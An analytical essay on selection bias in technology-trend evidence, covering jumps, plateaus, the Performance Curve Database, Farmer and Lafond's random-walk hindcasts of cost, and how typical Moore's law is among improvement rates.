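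### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how often technologies jump, using a sample that nobody had picked for its jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including aviation and condoms, and judged whether each had ever jumped, mostly by reading its Wikipedia article. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample.

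Sempere's 24% is below AI Impacts' 32%, as we would expect if looking for jumps had inflated AI Impacts' figure. His standard was also looser. He guessed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of his 12 cases as large and robust, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. The selection ratio in favour of trends with a jump is therefore about 1.5 using his 24% and about 5.4 using the 8%.

The guess of a third has some support. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies and found large, robust jumps in three of them. With such a small sample, the true share could easily be half or twice as high.

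The two collections also count different units. AI Impacts counted measures, such as the length of bridge spans, while Sempere counted fields over their entire history. The AI Impacts researcher pointed out that a broad field can contain many technologies, so even rare jumps will turn up somewhere in most fields. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow fields. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24%, though medium jumps were more common in the broad fields.

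A jump in a field may also not show up in the measure that matters to a forecaster. Sempere lists the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, a type invented in 1959 that was much easier to miniaturise than earlier ones. Yet the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate.

Sempere's rule avoids choosing technologies because they jumped, but it still favors successful ones, because Wikipedia's editors write histories of technologies that people remember. The list is therefore reasonable for estimating how often successful technologies jump, but poor for estimating how often promising technologies fail.

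### The list of plateaus

In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger marked by eye where progress stopped and resumed in eleven data series. He found 23 periods of progress, which lasted between 5 and 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21.

| Series | Origin | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
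|---|---|---|
| Average fuel efficiency of farm tractors | Sahal's book | 1940 (30) |
| Average pulling force of locomotives | Sahal's book | 1955 (10) |
| Average efficiency of steam power plants | Sahal's book | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Crewed altitude | Jump study | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed | Jump study | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Height of structures | Jump study | 1963 (46) |
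| Warmest superconductor | Jump study | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | Jump study | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Light intensity | Jump study | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Optical fibre, bandwidth times distance | Jump study | 1985 (5) |
| Bridge span | Jump study | 1937 (45) |

Devendra Sahal's book is *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981). The two entries for particle accelerators are slowdowns, because the accelerators' energy never stopped rising. Leaving out these entries raises the average plateau length from 21 to 22 years.

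Progress resumed after at least 14 of the 18 plateaus, so most of what sceptics might call the end of a trend was a pause. But a ten-year forecast of continued AI progress would be just as wrong if progress paused for two decades as if it stopped permanently.

### Three of the series

The crewed altitude record doubled from 11 km in 1923 to 22 km in 1935, then did not rise again until 1951. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), Heninger guesses that progress stopped because the Second World War drew scientists and engineers into more urgent work. Rocket aircraft then raised the record to 51 km, before Yuri Gagarin reached 327 km in April 1961. His flight was 23 years ahead of the trend for rocket aircraft, but only five years ahead of the trend for the latest and fastest of those aircraft.

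In 1966 the record for human distance from Earth was 1,369 km. Two years later, Apollo 8 flew to the Moon and raised it to more than 377,000 km. This mission accounts for about eight of the ten doublings between 1961 and 1970, so the apparent doubling time of ten and a half months poorly describes what happened. Apollo 13 got slightly farther in 1970, reaching 400,171 km, because it did not enter lunar orbit.

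That record lasted 56 years. Space Daily's *In April 2026, four Artemis II astronauts flew farther from Earth* (2026) reports that the crew reached 406,771 km on 6 April as they flew around the Moon. This ended the longest plateau on the list but raised the record by only 1.6%. Venus and Mars, the next destinations, are around a hundred times as far away even at their closest, so astronauts have nowhere to go that would raise the record by a moderate amount.

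The *land speed* data run from 1898 to 1997, and the record was flat for 63 of those 99 years. One plateau ended partly because officials changed the rules. In September 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 mph, but the car had three wheels and its engine didn't drive any of them, so the record was at first unofficial. In December 1964 the two governing bodies agreed to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels. No car with driven wheels has held the record since, and without the new rule the steepest part of the series would be missing.

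The current land speed record dates from October 1997, when a twin-jet car broke the sound barrier in Nevada. Freethink's *Why has no one broken the land speed record for 25 years?* names money as the only obstacle to breaking it. Heninger's series ends in 1997, so his 18 plateaus do not include the one since then.

Lack of money is a less plausible explanation for *superconductors*, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. The record then rose by roughly 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. As Grace recounts, a related material passed 90 kelvin the following year, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

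The record temperature for superconductivity then stalled for 27 years. This case is evidence against relying on either a predicted ceiling or a recent burst of progress. Experts had a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling, but the record reached four times that ceiling within two years. Anyone who concluded in 1988 that the faster pace would last was also wrong, even though a room-temperature superconductor would have been enormously valuable.

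### How the search for jumps favoured plateaus

Eight of the eleven plateau series come from the jump study, including crewed altitude, which a reader had suggested because it might contain a jump. The inclusion rule for jumps therefore also shaped the list of plateaus. Someone searching for abrupt graphs will find ones with a steep stretch next to a flatter one, and is less likely to notice smooth trends, which have no plateaus.

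A jump can also produce the plateau that follows it. If a record arrives 20 years ahead of its trend and engineers keep improving their methods at the old pace, the record will stay flat for about 20 years while they catch up. Three plateaus on the list begin within about a year of a jump that AI Impacts had measured: light intensity from 1943, after the invention of argon flashes; structure height from 1963, after a television mast was built in North Dakota; and superconductors from 1988.

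But this mechanism explains only part of what happened. The television mast was 20 years ahead of its trend, but the record then hardly rose for 46 years, so more than half of that plateau needs another explanation. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead, but its successors stalled for only 27 years.

The three series from Sahal's book provide a rough check, since they did not come from the search for jumps. Their five plateaus average 12 years, while the 13 from the jump study average 24, as we would expect if the search favoured long plateaus. However, Sahal's data stop by 1970, before at least two of his plateaus had ended, so the true difference may be smaller.

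### Records and costs

The eight series from the jump study are also records rather than costs. A record can't fall, and it stays flat in any year when nobody beats it, whether because nobody could, nobody wanted to or nobody would pay. A manufacturer sells its product every year, so a cost series gets a new price each year. That price can rise or fall, and it won't stay flat merely because nobody attempted a record.

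Suppose the top speed engineers can reach rises steadily, but someone funds a record attempt only once a decade on average, at random times. The chance of waiting more than 20 years for the next attempt is e⁻², or about 14%. The record would then show long plateaus and sudden jumps even though the achievable speed kept rising steadily.

The Paris Gun shows how demand can drive a record. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, roughly two and a half times as high as the previous record. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and often needed new barrels, and it was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, and that demand may have shaped the altitude trend more than technical progress did.

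The record for crewed altitude is a similar case. It stayed flat after 1970 because governments stopped paying for trips to the Moon, but the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit eventually fell a great deal. Someone who used the altitude record to judge progress in rocketry would have missed that drop in cost.

None of the eleven series tracks a cost or a price, so the list can't show how often technologies stop getting cheaper and is a weak guide to any trend that many customers pay to continue. Sahal's series come closest to such trends because they are industry averages for working machines, but even their plateaus can reflect what buyers want. For example, Heninger notes that falling fuel prices could reduce the incentive to build more efficient tractors.

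### Why plateaus may still be common

Heninger writes that performance trends "frequently" plateau after decades of progress. A list of examples can't establish this, because series without a plateau would have been left off. But six of the 38 trends in the jump study appear on the list with a real stop of at least five years, so at least about 16% of the study's trends plateaued. This minimum applies to a collection assembled to find jumps, not to technology in general.

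Products that people buy also seem to improve in bursts. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components to track 29 features, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each feature, they measured the level that only the top 1% of each year's products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Of 63 spells of such advances, 49 lasted a single year. They also cite Sood and Tellis (2005), who found that performance in 14 technologies across four markets rose in steps, with little improvement in between.

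M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79% of the improvement, compared with the third it would have supplied under steady growth. This figure has its own selection effect, because a window qualified only if its first year was unusually good. A feature that improved by a steady 20% a year would never meet the threshold for an advance, even though it would not be stagnant. There is good evidence that components improve unevenly, but weaker evidence that they stop improving for long.

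Heninger's list also leaves out some plateaus, including airspeed, the case that sceptics cite most readily. AI Impacts had collected airspeed data for its jump study, but those data end with the last record in 1976, so they don't show the decades of stagnation that followed. The list implies a stopping rate of about 4% per year of progress. That rate is too high if the search for jumps favoured uneven trends, and too low if many series end before their plateaus begin.

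The list also defines a plateau more strictly than the AI debate requires, since a series generally had to stop rising altogether to count. If the growth of METR's time horizon slowed from tenfold a year to 10% a year, the exponential forecasts would be badly wrong, but the slowdown might not count as a plateau under this definition.

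## The Performance Curve Database and its hindcasts

Costs are better suited than records to testing forecasts, because a cost series gets a new figure every year. In a *hindcast*, a researcher uses only the data up to some past year to forecast later costs, then compares the forecast with what followed. With enough cost series, a researcher can make thousands of hindcasts. The most thorough cost hindcasts use the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute.

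### How series got into the database

A *performance curve* tracks how a technology's unit cost or performance changes with time or cumulative production. A typical series in the database gives a product's inflation-adjusted unit cost and the number of units produced each year. The products range from transistors to beer. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used 62 of these series, each covering 10 to 39 years.

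They collected the figures from research articles, government reports and market research, and say they chose technologies based on what data were available. A series qualified if the unit kept the same function throughout and the record included both cost (or price) and production for at least ten consecutive years.

This rule excludes products that their makers withdrew after only six years, so it can introduce survivorship bias even though it doesn't depend on whether the cost fell.

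The researchers' sources probably strengthen this effect. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used much of the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and pointed out that it comes from published experience curves rather than a representative sample of products. An *experience curve* plots a product's unit cost against the total number produced so far. Authors have more reason to publish one when the cost falls than when it shows no clear trend. Many of the chemical series come from *Perspectives on Experience*, a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group.

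Lafond and colleagues say the data are likely to have "a strong sample bias". They also blame sample bias for an older rule of thumb, that costs fall by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production.

Nagy and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that using many independent series helps to make any biases random, so that they largely cancel out. That is a good argument about measurement errors, since one series may be too high where another is too low. But adding sources doesn't remove a bias that they all share, such as the one that would result if every source left out failed products.

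Nagy and colleagues mention that annual production rarely falls much in their database. Production falls before any product goes out of use, so the database seems to cover products mainly during their years of growth.

### Six formulas for falling cost

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas from the literature to see which best predicts costs. In the table, c is the unit cost, t is time, q is annual production and x is cumulative production. The other letters are constants fitted to each technology.

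| Formula | Cost | What drives the cost down |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalised | c = B e^(−at) | Time |
| Wright's law | c = B x^(−w) | Total production so far |
| Wright's law with a lag | The same, using last year's x | Total production up to a year ago |
| Goddard | c = B q^(−s) | The scale of current production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | c = B x^(−w) q^(−s) | Total production and scale |
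| Nordhaus | c = B x^(−w) e^(−at) | Total production and time |

In this generalised form, Moore's law is only the claim that a cost falls exponentially, at a rate that varies by technology. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, is named after an engineer who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936.

For every series and every possible starting year, the researchers fitted each formula to the earlier data and used it to forecast costs in the later years. They measured the error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast of double the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half the true cost.

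The Nordhaus formula fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. It has an extra constant, which can fit the noise in a short series. The other five formulas forecast about equally well. Wright's law did best, followed closely by Moore's law, which was somewhat worse at long horizons.

There is a simple reason why these two are so hard to separate. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = x₀e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

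c = B x₀^(−w) e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with a = wg. Devendra Sahal, whose data on tractors and locomotives AI Impacts used, pointed this out in 1979. In almost every series in the database, cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially.

When production growth slows, cost should fall more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues say they have too few examples to tell which is right. The scarcity of products past their growth years therefore leaves open whether progress depends on continued growth in production, which matters a great deal to anyone extending a trend.

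Lafond and colleagues later compared the two laws on 51 technologies. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, and the forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law. They had removed one technology, the electric range, because its production wasn't growing.

The errors grew faster and faster as the horizon lengthened, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by roughly 0.025 with each additional year. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from a household solar system. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range from 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom in 2020 and about 28 times in 2030. These ranges reflect typical errors, so a cost outside them would not be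 unusual.

### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to predict the size of the errors as well as the costs. They took 66 series, most of them from the Performance Curve Database, and used only the costs. Their model is a version of Moore's law with noise:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The *drift*, μ, is the average yearly change in that logarithm and is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. A drift of −0.10 means the cost typically falls by a little under 10% a year. The last term, nₜ, is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, the technology's volatility.

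This is a random walk. If costs instead followed a straight line with noise around it, they would soon return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year persists because each year starts from where the last one ended. Shocks therefore accumulate, so a forecaster should be less sure about the distant future than about next year.

The forecast itself is simple. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, and extends it for τ years from the latest cost:

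forecast of yₜ₊τ = yₜ + τ × (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ)/m

The average depends only on the first and last of the m + 1 costs, because the changes in between cancel out.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. One is that τ new shocks arrive. They are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The other is that the estimated drift is off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The past shocks that distorted the estimate have nothing to do with the future ones, so we can add the two parts:

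variance of the error = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

| Horizon τ, in years | A with 5 past changes | A with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 20 | 100 | 32 |

The length of the history hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on only five past changes, A is 100, and 80 of that comes from not knowing the drift. The typical error is proportional to the square root of A, so with five past changes it is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one.

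Shocks in the real data were not quite independent. An unusually good year tended to precede another good one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting each shock carry over partly into the next year, by a factor θ, which they assumed to be the same for every technology. The variance of the error then becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

With θ at zero, this is the same as A.

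### The 8,212 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond kept 53 of their 66 series and made every forecast that the data allowed. They based each forecast on just five yearly changes, because a short history leaves more years to forecast. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, and they used the 6,391 with a horizon of 20 years or less for their main results.

A 20% forecast error is ordinary for a computer chip but would be unusually large for beer. To compare technologies, they divided each error by the size the model predicts from the technology's recent volatility, the forecast horizon and the length of the history. If the model is right, the rescaled errors from all technologies and horizons should follow a single Student's t distribution. This resembles the normal bell curve but has fatter tails, in this case because the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility.

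With θ set to 0.63, the squared errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, and the pooled errors fitted the t distribution. To check the fit, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 datasets in which the model was true. Between 16% and 21% of these fitted the t distribution worse than the real data did, depending on how they measured the distance from it. With θ at zero, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

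Part of this agreement comes from the method. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, whereas the average value they measured in the individual series was only 0.27. The higher value may compensate for something else that the model leaves out. But a single value matched the errors at 20 different horizons, which it could easily have failed to do. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is well specified.

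They also found that forecasts improved with longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could use without losing more than two-thirds of the technologies. If drifts changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse, so this result is evidence that rates of improvement are fairly stable, at least in technologies with long records.

The 8,212 hindcasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because hindcasts from neighbouring years share most of their data and so tend to be wrong together. Long series also dominate. A series of T years supplies (T − 5)(T − 6)/2 hindcasts, so the 79-year series on American milk supplies 2,701, about a third of the total. Lafond and colleagues note that this series measures performance, not cost. Milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar panels together supply 65% of the hindcasts.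 Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change their results.

### The chance that solar panels would not get cheaper

As a demonstration, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels up to 2030. In 2013 a panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least that high. The formulas above give this figure with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15, the 33 yearly changes in the data and a θ of 0.63.

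The horizon is 17 years, so the model expects the logarithm of the price to fall by 17 × 0.10, or 1.7. That corresponds to a median price of about $0.15 per watt. The uncertainty follows in three steps:

A = 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8

A* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 25.8 = 66.2

standard deviation = 0.15 × √(66.2/1.40) = 1.03

For the price not to fall, its logarithm would have to end up at least 1.7 above the expected value, which is 1.65 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of this is 5%.

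The answer depends on how strongly shocks carry over from year to year:

| θ | Standard deviation | Chance that the price would not fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 3.1% |
| 0.63 | 1.03 | 5.0% |

The forecast takes only θ from the other technologies, with the drift and volatility estimated from solar's own history. The hindcasts matter mainly because they give a reason to trust the error formula. Any selection effect in the collection weakens that reason without visibly changing the 5%.

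Solar panel costs have fallen about as much as forecast. The median forecast for 2023 works out at $0.30 per watt, and *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical panel cost for that year of $0.26, in 2020 dollars. It also reports that costs have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with this method. Staying within them is fairly easy at long horizons, since the 95% interval for 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.13 per watt.

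### The thirteen series that dropped out

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 series because the technologies had not clearly improved. They tested whether the average yearly change was significantly below zero, using

t = −μ√(T − 1)/K

where μ and K are the drift and volatility over all T years of the series. They dropped a technology if there was more than a 10% chance of getting a t at least that high when the true drift was zero. A series could fail because its cost had hardly fallen, because it had fallen erratically, or because the record was short.

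The 13 removed series were four chemicals, corn, cane sugar, gas ranges and six of the ten energy series: Brazilian ethanol, gas-fired power, gas pipelines, petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity. Crude oil and nuclear electricity were the only two of the 66 series whose costs had risen on average. Nuclear's drift was +0.13 a year, although forecasters had for decades expected American nuclear power to cost about a third of what it actually cost.

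Farmer and Lafond begin by comparing the prices of coal, nuclear power and solar panels. The price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, nuclear power became more expensive, and solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper. Of the three, only solar panels are among the 53 technologies in the hindcasts.

They restricted the sample because they were "interested in technologies that are improving". This is sensible, since someone forecasting solar prices has little use for the price of corn. But a forecaster in the past would have known only whether a technology had improved so far. The test for improvement uses the whole series, including the years the hindcasts are supposed to predict, so the choice of technologies depends on what happened later, even though each forecast uses only earlier data.

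Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.08 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.05 a year for another ten. The technology ends up about 26% cheaper than it was at the start. Its average yearly change is −0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.067, which gives a t of 1.0. This is below the required 1.33, so the technology is excluded. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first ten years would have predicted less than a third of the eventual cost, but the hindcasts would not count that error.

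Now suppose that the cost stops falling after ten years and stays level. The average change is −0.04, t is 4.4, and the technology easily passes the test. The test therefore tends to remove trends that reversed, but it can keep trends that levelled off after years of progress. This makes it less harmful than it might seem for someone worried about plateaus.

The effect on the measured errors may also be small. By the formula above, restoring all 13 series would add 1,717 hindcasts, an increase of about a fifth, and only 105 of them would be for nuclear power. A technology with rising costs isn't necessarily hard to forecast, because the method would extend the rise. Nagy and colleagues found that cane sugar, one of the 13, was among the technologies with the smallest errors.

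The exclusions matter far more for any claim about how often technologies get cheaper. All 53 technologies in the hindcasts improved because the hindcasts excluded the 13 that didn't. Even the full set of 66, of which 80% improved, can't show how often technologies improve in general. If improving technologies were four times as likely as others to have a published series, an 80% share in the database would mean that only about half of all technologies had improved.

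The answer also depends on what we count as a technology. Farmer and Lafond mention that they and others examined the prices of more than a hundred minerals and found that all of them stayed remarkably flat over a century. If we added a hundred minerals to the 66 series, the share with a clear improvement would fall from 80% to about 32%. Mining is a technology too, and Farmer and Lafond treat coal as one in their own comparison, but we can't tell from the hindcasts whether minerals should be included.

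### Chemicals up to 1972

Chemicals make up 43 of the 66 series and 39 of the 53 that Farmer and Lafond kept. Because most chemical series are short, they supply only 36% of the hindcasts. But they provide most of the variety, so the many technologies Farmer and Lafond refer to are mostly plastics, fibres, solvents and metals.

Many of these series stop around 1972 because the Boston Consulting Group published its book that year. Manufacturers make many of these chemicals from oil or gas, and oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Although nobody chose the end date to hide the effect of this rise, the series cover an unusually favourable period for the industry and end just before a severe test of its trends.

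The measurements also have weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond would have preferred units that stayed comparable over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does, but television sets improved so much over the decades that their price understates the progress. A few series record prices instead of costs, and prices also change with profit margins. Correcting these problems would have taken a prohibitive amount of work, and excluding every doubtful series would have left little data.

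They regard their results as a lower bound on how well such forecasts could do, because better data would probably reduce the errors. Less noisy data plausibly would, but a more representative sample could increase them, so we can't tell whether the two problems together make the forecasts look more or less accurate than they are.

### Why random halves cannot reveal the bias

To check whether their choice of data mattered, Farmer and Lafond removed about half of the 53 technologies at random and repeated the analysis. They did this 10,000 times. The forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way each time, apart from some random variation.

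This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies. It can't show whether the 53 are typical of technology in general, because every random half is drawn from the same 53. That set excludes nuclear power and any product without ten years of measurements.

The check can miss a bias completely, as a made-up case shows. Suppose trend forecasts work for 50 of 100 existing technologies and fail for the other 50, and a database contains 45 of the technologies for which they work and 5 of those for which they fail. Forecasts then work for 90% of the technologies in the database. If we draw random halves of the database, the average success rate will also be about 90%, and most halves will be close to that. The halves give similar figures, all far from the true figure of 50%.

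A more useful check would change the inclusion rule, either by putting the 13 series back or by applying the test of improvement only to the years before each forecast. Anyone can try this, because Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) makes all 66 series public. But neither change would add the products that never had a series. To include those, a researcher would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the new products in an old trade catalogue, and find out what became of each.

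### Slower progress at long horizons

The hindcasts contain one sign that trends weaken over time. At longer horizons, costs tended to be higher than forecast, so progress was slightly slower than the earlier trend implied. Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this difference from chance up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that they found evidence that it was real.

They caution that they had much less data at those horizons. A 12-year hindcast needs a series of at least 18 years, and only 20 of the 53 technologies have one. Only nine have a series long enough for a 20-year hindcast. Those nine supply 121 hindcasts, 54 of them from milk. The shortfall could therefore reflect the history of a few products.

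Excluding technologies without a clear improvement over the whole period should make trends look more durable than they are, yet the shortfall still appeared. It might well be larger in a sample without that filter.

The error formula does not account for such a shortfall, because it is based on the assumption that costs are as likely to end up below the forecast as above it at any horizon. The hindcasts support this assumption for horizons of up to about a decade, but the formula did worst at horizons of 20 or 30 years.

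### What the researchers have done since

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. It draws on work on cost trends, patent networks and the spread of technologies, and on a 2022 study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer that used the Second World War as a natural experiment.

The war is useful because governments ordered weapons for military reasons, not because prices had fallen. Normally, lower prices also lead people to buy more, so it is hard to tell whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise production. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the study indicates that higher demand did lower costs, but also that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend made about equally good forecasts, even in wartime.

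The group has also warned others about selection. A chapter that Baumgärtner wrote with Farmer and two others in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) criticises energy forecasters for leaving out data selectively and fitting noise. One of its examples is a 2017 forecast by Hansen and colleagues, who fitted S-curves to solar and wind capacity up to 2015 and concluded that the total would level off at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030. Total capacity had already reached 2.4 terawatts by 2023. The chapter recommends testing any new method on many technologies, particularly ones that have already matured. The chemical series that end in 1972 fit that advice poorly, because they stop while production is still growing.

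In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer applied the method to the cost of solar and wind power in individual countries. They collected about 20,000 data points, with cost data for 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind. Rich countries are overrepresented in the data. They split the cost of electricity into its parts. For solar, the cost of the panels and the remaining cost of building a plant, such as installation and permits, had both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. For wind, the cost of the turbines had fallen by about 4% a year, but the remaining building costs had not fallen.

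If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wind will cost about $43 and slowly approach a floor of around $35. The solar figure assumes that costs keep falling with time, as in Moore's law. If costs depend on production instead, as in Wright's law, solar would cost $12 to $15, because its rapid growth in production must eventually slow.

The wind forecast shows how a cost can level off without any change in the underlying trends. Suppose turbines make up 90% of a total cost and get 4% cheaper every year, while the other 10% stays fixed. The total falls by 3.6% a year at first, 3.1% after 25 years, 2.2% after 50 years, and only 0.5% after 100 years. In the early decades, this decline would be hard to distinguish from an exponential trend, as an S-curve is when it is far below its ceiling.

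A series that covers only the turbines will never show this floor, and the wind series among the 53 technologies covers only Danish turbines. Whoever chooses the unit therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a plateau can appear. Farmer and Lafond recognized this problem for solar and said their forecast covered only the panels, because they lacked consistent data on the rest.

Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their model of the differences between countries on later data, but not their global model of panel and turbine costs. They write that such a test would be meaningless with only two short series, and that earlier work had already tested the method on many technologies. That decision is reasonable, but it means that confidence in forecasts for 2050 still depends partly on the old database and on what its inclusion rule left out.

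INET Oxford's programme on forecasting technological change will build a broader data collection, hosted by Our World in Data, that covers the energy transition and how fast AI tools spread and improve. The collection would have less survivorship bias if its compilers began following technologies early and kept recording those that fail.

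## Moore's law compared with the improvement rates of other technologies

Moore's law is probably the best-known technology trend. Strictly, it concerns the number of transistors on a chip, but transistors also got cheaper as they shrank. Their price is one of the 66 series that Farmer and Lafond collected, so we can check how typical the price trend is.

### Transistors among the 66 series

With a drift of μ, the cost changes by a factor of e^μ in a typical year, so it falls by 1 − e^μ. For transistors, μ is −0.50, so the cost falls by 39% in a typical year.

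| Series | Drift | Fall in cost per year | Years to halve | Times cheaper after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 57% | 0.8 | 4,400 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 44% | 1.2 | 330 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 39% | 1.4 | 150 |
| Memory chips | −0.45 | 36% | 1.5 | 90 |
| Laser diodes | −0.36 | 30% | 1.9 | 37 |
| Polyester fibre | −0.12 | 11% | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Median of all 66 | −0.06 | 6% | 12 | 1.8 |

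Polyester fibre ranks sixth, with no other technology between it and laser diodes. After ten years, a product improving at the median rate costs a little over half as much as before, while a transistor costs less than 1% as much.

The collection's only four hardware series are all among its five fastest-improving. A forecaster who classes AI as a computing technology could therefore treat a yearly fall of 30% to 44% as normal, while one who classes it as an industrial product would expect about 6%. But four series are weak evidence about computing hardware in general. The collection has no printers or keyboards, for example.

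The transistor trend is also unusually steady for one so fast. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement. Their fitted line implies a volatility of about 0.40 for transistors, which have a drift of −0.50, but the actual figure is 0.24. Someone who uses Moore's law as a model for another fast trend is therefore likely to underestimate that trend's volatility.

### Regression to the mean

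A trend picked because it was extreme will, on average, look less extreme afterwards, even if nothing about the technology has changed. This is *regression to the mean*. A measured rate reflects both the technology's underlying rate and luck during the years measured. The fastest trend in a large group has probably had unusually good luck, and there is no reason to expect that luck to continue.

Suppose 100 technologies have a true drift of −0.06 and a volatility of 0.08, and we measure each over ten yearly changes. The measured drifts will differ by chance, with a standard error of 0.08/√10, or about 0.025. The fastest of the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard errors from the average, at −0.12, the same figure as for polyester fibre. Over the next ten years we should expect it to fall at −0.06 like the others, so an observer who had singled it out would conclude that its progress had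 halved.

Luck can't explain why the drift for transistors is so far from the median. That drift is estimated from 37 yearly changes and has a standard error of 0.04, which puts it 11 standard errors from the median. The drift for DNA sequencing is estimated from only 12 changes in a much more volatile series, so its standard error is 0.24.

We can estimate how much of each rate would last. If true drifts follow a bell curve with mean M and standard deviation S, the best estimate of a technology's true drift is

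M + r × (measured drift − M), where r = S²/(S² + K²/n)

Here K is the technology's volatility and n is the number of yearly changes. For the 66 series, M is about −0.09 and S is about 0.14. This gives an r of 0.93 for transistors, whose estimate moves only from −0.50 to −0.47, and 0.25 for DNA sequencing, whose estimate moves from −0.84 to −0.28. The true drifts clearly don't follow a bell curve, because five of them lie far from the rest. The formula therefore probably corrects DNA sequencing too much.

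A second record of DNA sequencing suggests that a correction like this is right. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists a series for 1970 to 2004, mostly earlier than Farmer and Lafond's. In that series, the amount of DNA that a dollar could sequence grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.29 a year. The close match with 0.28 is a coincidence, but DNA sequencing clearly improved more slowly over the long run than during the burst that put it at the top of the table.

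### Moore's law as evidence of stagnation

A technology's underlying rate of improvement can also change, and a technology usually becomes famous during its best years. This matters for the debate over whether technological progress as a whole has slowed. Writers who think progress has slowed often cite Moore's law, because it has become so much harder to sustain.

One objection, raised in online discussion of this literature, is that people choose Moore's law as a measure of progress because of its extraordinary past, not at random. Any measure chosen this way will probably do worse later on, so comparing its past with its present tends to show a slowdown even if technology in general is advancing as fast as ever. If the price of solar panels has levelled off by 2060, for example, economists may cite it as a sign of stagnation and overlook whatever has started to improve quickly in the meantime.

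This is only a tendency. People would also pick vaccines for their past successes, and that field later produced Covid vaccines remarkably quickly.

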